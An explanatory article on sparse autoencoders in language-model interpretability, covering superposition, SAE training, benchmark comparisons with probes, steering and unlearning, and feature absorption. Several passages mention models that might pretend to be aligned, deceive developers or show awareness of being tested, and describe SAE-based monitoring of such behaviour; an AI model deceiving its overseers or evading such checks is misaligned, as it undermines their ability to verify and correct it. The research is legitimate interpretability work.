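# Does the failure of sparse autoencoders count against interpretability as a whole?

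## Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and what was hoped of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. For some years its leading method for language models was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's internal states into parts that people can try to interpret one at a time. Since early 2025 SAEs have done badly in many tests, and researchers disagree about whether those results count against interpretability as a whole or only against SAEs.

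Interpretability research exists because nobody writes a language model's abilities into it by hand. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, but they cannot read from those numbers how the finished model translates or writes code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network's decisions, which is to know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. "Mechanistic" interpretability is the branch of the field that studies the computation itself, rather than which words of the input mattered most.

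### Activations, features and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Later layers compute from these lists, so whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far, such as its language or subject, must be somewhere in them.

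In some layers each number in the list is the output of one neuron, so the obvious plan is to find out what each neuron responds to. This works quite well for a few networks. Some image models, for example, have neurons that respond to curves and little else. The plan mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called "polysemantic", and they make neuron-by-neuron reading close to useless because a high value could mean any of several unrelated things.

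Researchers therefore began to study features instead of single neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic or being about a bridge. Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. Under this assumption, when a feature is present, the network adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the activation, and the size of the multiple gives the strength of the feature. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of these scaled vectors. This fits an old observation about word representations, that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

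### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 500 neurons could hold at most 500 features. Language models seem to represent far more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the models of the time already stored information about people of quite modest fame, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

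A small example shows how this can work, and when it stops working. Take a two-dimensional plane and three features whose arrows have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. To read a feature, the network projects the activation onto that feature's arrow. Suppose only the feature at 0 degrees is active, with strength 1. Its reading is 1. The other two arrows are each 120 degrees from the activation, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so their readings are both −0.5. The network then applies a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The readings become 1, 0 and 0, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without error.

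If the features at 0 and 120 degrees are both active with strength 1, the measured strength of each is 1 from itself plus −0.5 from the other. That gives 0.5, half its true strength. If all three features are active with strength 1, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If each of the three features is present in one token out of a hundred, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any of them contains a clash. If each is present half the time, four in seven do. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles than the plane does, and the false readings between any two of these directions are small. A slightly negative offset before the ReLU removes most of the remaining false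 readings.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were often present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

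The researchers in those experiments had invented the features, so they knew what there was to find. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe superposition in language models as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

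If the hypothesis is right, reading a network means working backwards from the mixed activations to the directions that went into them. Recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one is generally impossible unless nearly all the entries in the long list are zero. Mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied that sparse case for decades under the name of sparse dictionary learning. The SAE is a simple way of doing it that takes little compute.

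Researchers start by running the model over a large body of text and saving its activations at one chosen place. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. They then train the SAE on the saved activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Call one activation x. The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

It subtracts a fixed list of numbers, b_dec, which serves as a common starting point for all activations. It multiplies the result by a matrix, W_enc, which turns the activation into a much longer list. It adds an offset, b_enc, and the ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The outcome, f, may have eight or a hundred times as many entries as x, with nearly all of them at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

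x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder takes the columns whose entries in f are above zero, scales each by its entry, adds them up and puts b_dec back. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the entries in f. λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a sparser f.

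A latent is one entry of this dictionary, meaning one position in f together with its column in W_dec. Many papers call latents "features". Separate words are useful here because the dispute is about whether a latent matches a feature that the model itself uses.

The three arrows in the plane illustrate the effect of the penalty. If the SAE has a latent for each of the true directions, an activation at 120 degrees needs one latent with value 1, and the penalty is λ. If the SAE has instead learned latents pointing left, right, up and down, it can still rebuild the activation perfectly, but it needs 0.5 of "left" and about 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of about 1.37λ. Over many sparse examples, the true directions give a lower penalty.

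The same arithmetic can also favour a latent that matches no single feature of the model. When the features at 0 and 120 degrees occur together, their sum is an arrow of length 1 at 60 degrees. Describing it with the two true latents adds 2λ to the loss, while a single extra latent at 60 degrees would add only λ. The loss favours short descriptions of activations, and these match the model's own features only if the features are sparse and do not keep occurring in fixed combinations. The loss also does not depend on what the model later does with an activation. Bricken and colleagues treated this as an advantage, because a latent's effects on the model's output are not used to train the SAE and can therefore serve as an independent check.

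Training could lower the penalty without making f sparser, by making the entries of f tiny and the columns of W_dec correspondingly long, so researchers fix the columns at length 1 or include their length in the penalty. The penalty also pushes down the values of latents that should be high. Several variants from 2024 address this, as Barez and colleagues explain. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

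The latents in a trained SAE have numbers but no names. To label one, a person reads passages of text on which it is active, guesses what they have in common, and then checks whether switching the latent off or forcing it up changes the model's output as the guess predicts. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined seemed to stand for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% at the higher activation levels. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. One of the researchers also scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for latents was 12, on a scale where the team thought anything above 8 quite interpretable, and the median for neurons was 0, meaning the scorer had no hypothesis.

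Labelling thousands of latents by hand is impractical, let alone millions, so researchers ask a language model to describe each one. They then test the description by having a model predict, from the description alone, where the latent will be active in new text.

### Probes and steering

A linear probe, an older tool than the SAE, starts from a property that the researcher has already chosen, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher collects labelled examples, saves the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a direction in the space of activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a simple form, although the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues class SAEs among the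 methods that find roles for a network's components, and probes among those that find components for a given role. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels and no property chosen in advance, which was a large part of its appeal.

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations has a causal effect on its output. While the model is running, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction and watches what changes in the output. The direction can come from a probe, a column of an SAE's decoder, or the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) held a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its highest observed value in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They then told the model that they had invented the saying "stop and smell the roses". The model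 called the user an unmatched genius, whereas without steering it replied that the phrase was an old one. This is good evidence that the direction can produce flattery, but weaker evidence about the model's ordinary flattery, since activations never reach such levels without steering.

### Three aims

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding joins rather different aims with an "or", and a failed test of SAEs has different implications for each.

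The most ambitious aim is to explain everything a model computes in terms people can follow. SAEs were meant to supply the list of parts for this explanation. Bricken and colleagues argue that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody could search it without first splitting it into pieces that can be understood separately. To measure their progress, they replaced the activations of the layer they studied with an SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer gave to its predictions, and 94.5% with their largest SAE. They advise caution about these figures because each further percent probably takes many more latents than the last. A complete explanation also has to cover how the parts in one layer produce those in the next.

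Discovery requires much less: learning something true and useful about a model that was not known before, even if the rest remains unexplained. SAEs were meant to provide something like a book's index, which a reader can browse without already knowing what to look up. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant had played basketball, then switched off latents one at a time to see which mattered for the answer, Sacramento. The five that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look very much like intermediate steps of the reasoning. They acknowledge that they picked a tidy example. A dictionary with large gaps can still be useful for discovery, provided that it reveals things simpler methods would have missed.

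Verification, the aim closest to AI safety, means establishing that a model is aligned, that is, that it pursues what its developers intend and does not, for example, deceive them. Barez and colleagues note that tests of behaviour can reveal that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a full list of features would make such negative claims possible. For example, it might let researchers show that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. They did not expect to find models with no deception feature at all, since any model that represents the world has to represent lying. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

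An incomplete dictionary also limits verification more than the other aims. The reconstructions from the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That gap is acceptable for exploring the model but not for certifying it, because the dangerous part may be in what the reconstructions missed.

### The rise of SAEs, 2022 to 2024

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. Before the end of the year, the AI safety company Conjecture had tried the simplest form of the second approach and reported the results in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers first made artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. To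 their slight surprise, a plain SAE recovered those features almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. Results on a small language model looked different enough from those on the artificial data that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right features. They published early so that others could use the method.

Anthropic's team had meanwhile tried to train models without superposition and found that the neurons stayed polysemantic anyway. The team turned to SAEs and published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Its main example was a set of 4,096 latents from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Another group had independently reached similar results. Researchers quickly became more optimistic. In its public announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic said it hoped to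 monitor and steer models from the inside and described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues scaled up the method, training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. They found latents for insecure code, secrecy and an AI biding its time, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. They wrote that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly might be.

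Few people dwelt on the caveats. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge latent turned up, which made it mention the Golden Gate constantly. Other groups released trained SAEs for open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2, so newcomers could start work without training anything. The interpretability researcher agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, recalls that excitement peaked in 2024 and describes colleagues who later said flatly that SAEs do not work. An early setback came in January 2025, when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the usual quality scores for SAEs were broadly similar on trained language models and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

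## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods on practical tasks

If the usual quality scores are similar for a trained model and a random one, researchers need another way to tell whether an SAE works. One way is to test it on a task defined without reference to interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests, and compare it with a simpler method, called the baseline. An SAE that cannot beat the baseline has failed as a tool for that task, even if its latents match something in the model.

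The main advantage of such a test is that it can be scored without a list of the model's true features. Its main weakness is that a bad score can have more than one cause. The SAE's latents may be poor, or the baseline may have been so good that nothing could have beaten it.

### Detecting harmful requests

The best-known test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs and had released the Gemma Scope collection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, SAEs should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task where SAEs might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using the activations at layer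 20. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar kinds of text. An ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation, so it can easily pick up accidental regularities in its training examples. A sparse SAE probe is a classifier that uses only a few latents. If those latents represent concepts such as violence or danger, the probe should rely on those concepts and keep working when the style of the requests changes.

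To test this, the team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 were "out of distribution", which means they came from different sources and used different disguises. Some of the harmful requests carried jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals, and the team kept two of these jailbreaks out of the training set. It also built harmless requests around harmful texts, which a probe that only detected alarming words would get wrong. For instance, a training prompt might ask how many words a nasty passage contained, and an out-of-distribution prompt might ask for the passage in capital letters.

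The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on one SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. Using five latents closed most of the gap, and a probe on about twenty was nearly perfect on text like its training data but distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. The researchers suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

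The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so that the probes could use all the latents and were no longer handicapped by sparsity. Out of distribution, these probes still scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAE. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking one pair in twenty wrongly instead of one in a thousand. In distribution, the drop was only about 0.002. The SAE's reconstructions therefore lacked some of the information that the probes needed out of distribution.

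The result counts somewhat less against SAEs because the baseline scored 0.999, so the test could show an SAE doing worse but had almost no room to show one doing better. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, which the team had used to find and remove misleading patterns in the training data. Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations for the failure, some to do with the SAEs and others with the concept of harmful intent. They call the result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction.

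### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from whether a name belongs to a basketball player to whether one sentence logically follows from another. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote this paper and also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent, although both researchers had good reason to want SAEs to succeed.

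For each task, the researchers took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of the text and passed it through an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. They compared this approach with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe.

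Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a hypothetical practitioner who already had the five standard methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and only that method's score on fresh test data counts. This "quiver of arrows" test, as they call it, avoids comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline, which would favor the SAEs because the best of many attempts tends to look good by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

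That was not very surprising, because a plain probe with enough data leaves little room for improvement. The researchers expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. They also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

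One of those eight shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description read "mentions of living rooms". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUROC fell to 0.64. The description fit the text used to generate it but did not correctly describe how the latent would behave on other text.

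Kantamneni and colleagues also examined a result that favoured SAEs. In October 2024 an Anthropic team had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. That team had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of the datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes were now using the whole prompt, while the ordinary probes used a single token. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to draw on, the SAEs' share dropped to 8.7%.

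Newer SAE designs have not clearly helped. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend in performance across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, but it was too small to distinguish from noise. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a modified SAE that scored about 0.004 AUROC below a standard SAE in a pilot on 113 labelled tasks, though the pilot used only one small model.

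Kantamneni and colleagues themselves raise the most important reservation about all these results, which is that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a mild advantage. If so, a method could find the features it was meant to find and still fail this kind of test. The test does rule out the more practical hope that SAE latents would make better detectors than logistic regression on a few labelled examples.

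### Steering

Steering is a different task because it requires changing what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for both detection and steering, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For detection, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. For steering, it has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary request, for example by bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks where to go today.

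A second language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any of them gives zero overall. A method therefore gains nothing by steering the model so strongly that its answers include the concept but are incoherent.

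The averages below are over two layers in each of the two models. "Difference in means" uses the gap between average activations on texts with and without the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
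| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two SAE rows differ only in how Wu and colleagues picked the latent. Detection was poor when they relied on the published descriptions, but close to the other methods when they chose the latent that did best on labelled examples. Most of the failure at detection therefore came from the descriptions, since a suitable latent usually existed. But a researcher with labelled examples can use them to train a linear probe, which does slightly better than the SAE.

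Poor steering is less specific to SAEs than the benchmark's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests. The linear probe, which was among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. Difference in means scored somewhat higher than the SAE but barely a quarter as high as prompting. The large gap is between prompting and adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, whichever method supplies the direction. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting has an advantage here that has little to do with how well anyone understands the model's internals.

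In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They suspected that bad labels and a bad choice of latents had worsened the SAEs' results. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic, and looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and seldom elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag and tuned the steering strength separately for each, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score in AxBench on several of the sites, but it remained below prompting.

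This shows that the original benchmark understated what SAE latents can do, but it is not a like-for-like comparison. AxBench tests every method on the same concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure selects concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. They also took the LoRA score from the earlier benchmark instead of running LoRA again on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than it had on the old concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, for confirming that a label is right.

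Another comparison, which does not involve prompting, appears in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. It uses CLaS-Bench, which tests whether a method can make a Llama model answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Adding a direction works very well on this task. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations but half that, 42.3, on SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, so the survey does not attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

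### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing some knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. Fine-tuning can suppress knowledge, but developers can't be sure whether it is gone or only hidden. An SAE could plausibly have an advantage here, because if its latents stood for topics, a developer could see which topics were being switched off.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on the subject. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for the first model. They then looked for latents that were often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles.

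Setting a latent to zero, the natural way to remove it, had no effect. In one example, the latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection. With it set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when the researchers forced the latent to a strongly negative value each time it became active. At about −20, the model switched to one particular wrong answer, again with a probability above 0.99. A model that had lost the knowledge would be expected to guess, so the intervention seems more likely to have disrupted the model whenever the topic came up.

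A control experiment gave mixed support to that reading. The researchers still used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation in a random latent's direction. In the newer model, unlearning became much less effective, so the direction mattered. In the older model, it worked about as well as before, which suggests that the latents served mostly as detectors and that any large enough disturbance would have worked.

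Farrell and colleagues compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model so that its activations on dangerous text become scrambled. Both methods could lower the model's score on the biology questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more harm to the model's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as geography and American history, but less harm to its predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the technique for intervening with them would have to improve substantially to be competitive.

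RMU is also imperfect, since other researchers had already recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU-treated model. Later SAE methods either intervene only on selected inputs or use latents to guide changes to the weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that nobody can rank these methods fairly until they are tested on the same target knowledge, with the same tests of what the model retains and the same attempts to recover the erased knowledge.

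The evidence against SAEs is strongest for detection, where linear probes performed best. Linear probes also read a model's activations, so this result counts against SAEs but not against reading activations in general. In steering, most methods that add a direction to the activations performed poorly compared with prompting. In unlearning, the SAE did worse on one measure of side effects and better on the other.

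### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of these tasks start with a property that someone has already named. SAEs were also meant to let people browse a model's features without knowing in advance what to look for, and the results for that use in the same studies are more encouraging.

While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that all the harmful examples were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have done well by relying on punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

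Kantamneni and colleagues reported similar findings. One latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mostly to full stops, which separated the two groups because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space. Another latent, which seemed to detect bad grammar, often failed to match the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them.

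They then checked whether these discoveries had required an SAE. A simpler method could have made them too. An ordinary logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, was most active on punctuation, which points to the full stops. A similar probe trained on the grammar labels also picked out mislabelled sentences. The SAE still had some advantages. Its single latent was considerably more accurate than the baseline on the mislabelled sentences, and an SAE can reveal several separate patterns, whereas a probe blends them into one direction.

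These discoveries were also about datasets. Smith and colleagues remark that SAEs had proved useful for investigating data as much as models. A team could run an SAE for a small open model over the data it plans to use on a large one. This is useful, but it does little to help researchers learn about a particular model.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which first appeared in June 2025, propose a rule to explain SAEs' mixed results. Detection, steering and unlearning take a concept as input, while the tasks on which SAEs do well produce one as output. They conclude that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts, where "unknown" means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand.

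They offer reasons for expecting this split. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain any information that the activation lacks, and a probe with enough labelled data should do at least as well without them. Bad latents also do less harm in discovery. Suppose a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. A researcher can then label the headlines for that topic directly and check whether the pattern holds. This check works even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines, whereas a detector that missed half of the harmful requests would be useless.

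Their strongest example compares an SAE with other methods at discovering which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as the clicks on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the latents that predicted the outcome and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, sorting the texts by topic or counting phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

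The other main example concerns a model's own workings. Researchers at Anthropic used methods closely related to SAEs to study how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model was planning the rhyme, and further interventions supported this. Few people would have trained a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

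The rule fits the results that existed in June 2025 fairly well, but it has exceptions on both sides. SAEs had already beaten baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming, when labelled examples were scarce. They had also shown promise for unlearning in image generators. Both tasks involve acting on known concepts. In the other direction, Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in their datasets that were unknown beforehand, but logistic regression could find them too.

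Differences in baselines, available labels and how researchers select latents could also explain much of the disagreement between studies, without the rule about known and unknown concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss two studies of text classification with SAEs, one favourable and one not, both about known concepts. The two studies differ in their baselines, since the favourable one compared SAEs only with probes on the last token. It is hard to separate this explanation from the rule because most of the strict comparisons so far have been on known concepts, where scoring is easy.

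Results published since June 2025 come closer to testing the rule's claim about known concepts. SAE steering still performs worse than prompting in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments, and worse than difference in means in CLaS-Bench, as the rule predicts. But better selection of latents closed more of the gap than a strict reading of the rule would suggest. In the 2026 version of their paper, Peng and colleagues soften their position, acknowledging a growing number of positive results on known concepts and saying only that SAEs "may be less effective" there. This claim is easier to defend, but it rules out fewer possible results.

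The half about discovery is supported more by examples than by tests. Peng and colleagues list several newer findings. One SAE analysis showed that a larger model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another, of the human ratings that developers use to train chat models, found that raters often preferred toxic responses. Peng and colleagues credit SAEs with these findings, but do not say how much another method would have found in the same data.

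Anthropic uses SAEs in a similar way. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe how researchers routinely find a transcript where a model behaves worryingly and check which latents were active. Some of these latents point to broader tendencies, such as signs of distress or of awareness that the model is being tested, and researchers can then use them to search other transcripts. People hoped SAEs would lead to this kind of discovery, and Anthropic is using them for it on models it deploys.

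The routine is also laborious, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation. On a puzzle that the model had got wrong, the ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged SAE's latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for picking out a given turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary SAE's latents.

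That comparison was between two SAEs. To support the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, someone would have to give the same transcripts to a team without SAEs, or to a language model that simply reads the text, and count what each finds. The closest tests so far are audits in which teams search a model for a deliberately hidden objective.

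## Whether sparse autoencoders find features the model really uses

An SAE's latents may also be easy to label, and even useful, without being the features the model computes with. Comparing the SAE with a linear probe would not reveal this failure, which for some purposes is worse than performing below the probe. Someone who wants to explain how a model reached an answer, or to show that no deception feature was involved, needs latents that match the model's own features. Otherwise the explanation describes the SAE and not the model. Training does not guarantee a match, because the loss rewards only sparse, accurate reconstructions of the model's activations.

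### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary is spread over several narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an example from the Gemma Scope SAEs, where one latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more worried, because separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a single latent for punctuation. If the model uses a general punctuation feature, the dictionary would then have no latent for it.

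Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but has gaps. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to represent words beginning with "S". It activated on most such tokens but did not activate on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A latent for "short" in its various forms activated instead.

To find the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect a first letter "S" and compared its direction with the SAE's latents. The "short" latent pointed in the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, which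 showed that the "short" latent had absorbed the general feature on that token.

The sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. The token "short" always has both features. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the "starts with S" latent stays off. A pure "short" latent is unnecessary because the word always starts with S.

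Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial activations made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in larger or sparser SAEs.

The same thing can happen wherever one concept implies another, which is very common. A latent labelled "deception" might fail to activate on one kind of deception because a narrower latent covers it. A reader couldn't tell this from the label, since it is based on text where the latent is active.

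### Different runs, different latents

An SAE's matrices start as random numbers. If training finds the model's own features, those numbers should matter little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting numbers.

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other and maximizes the average similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

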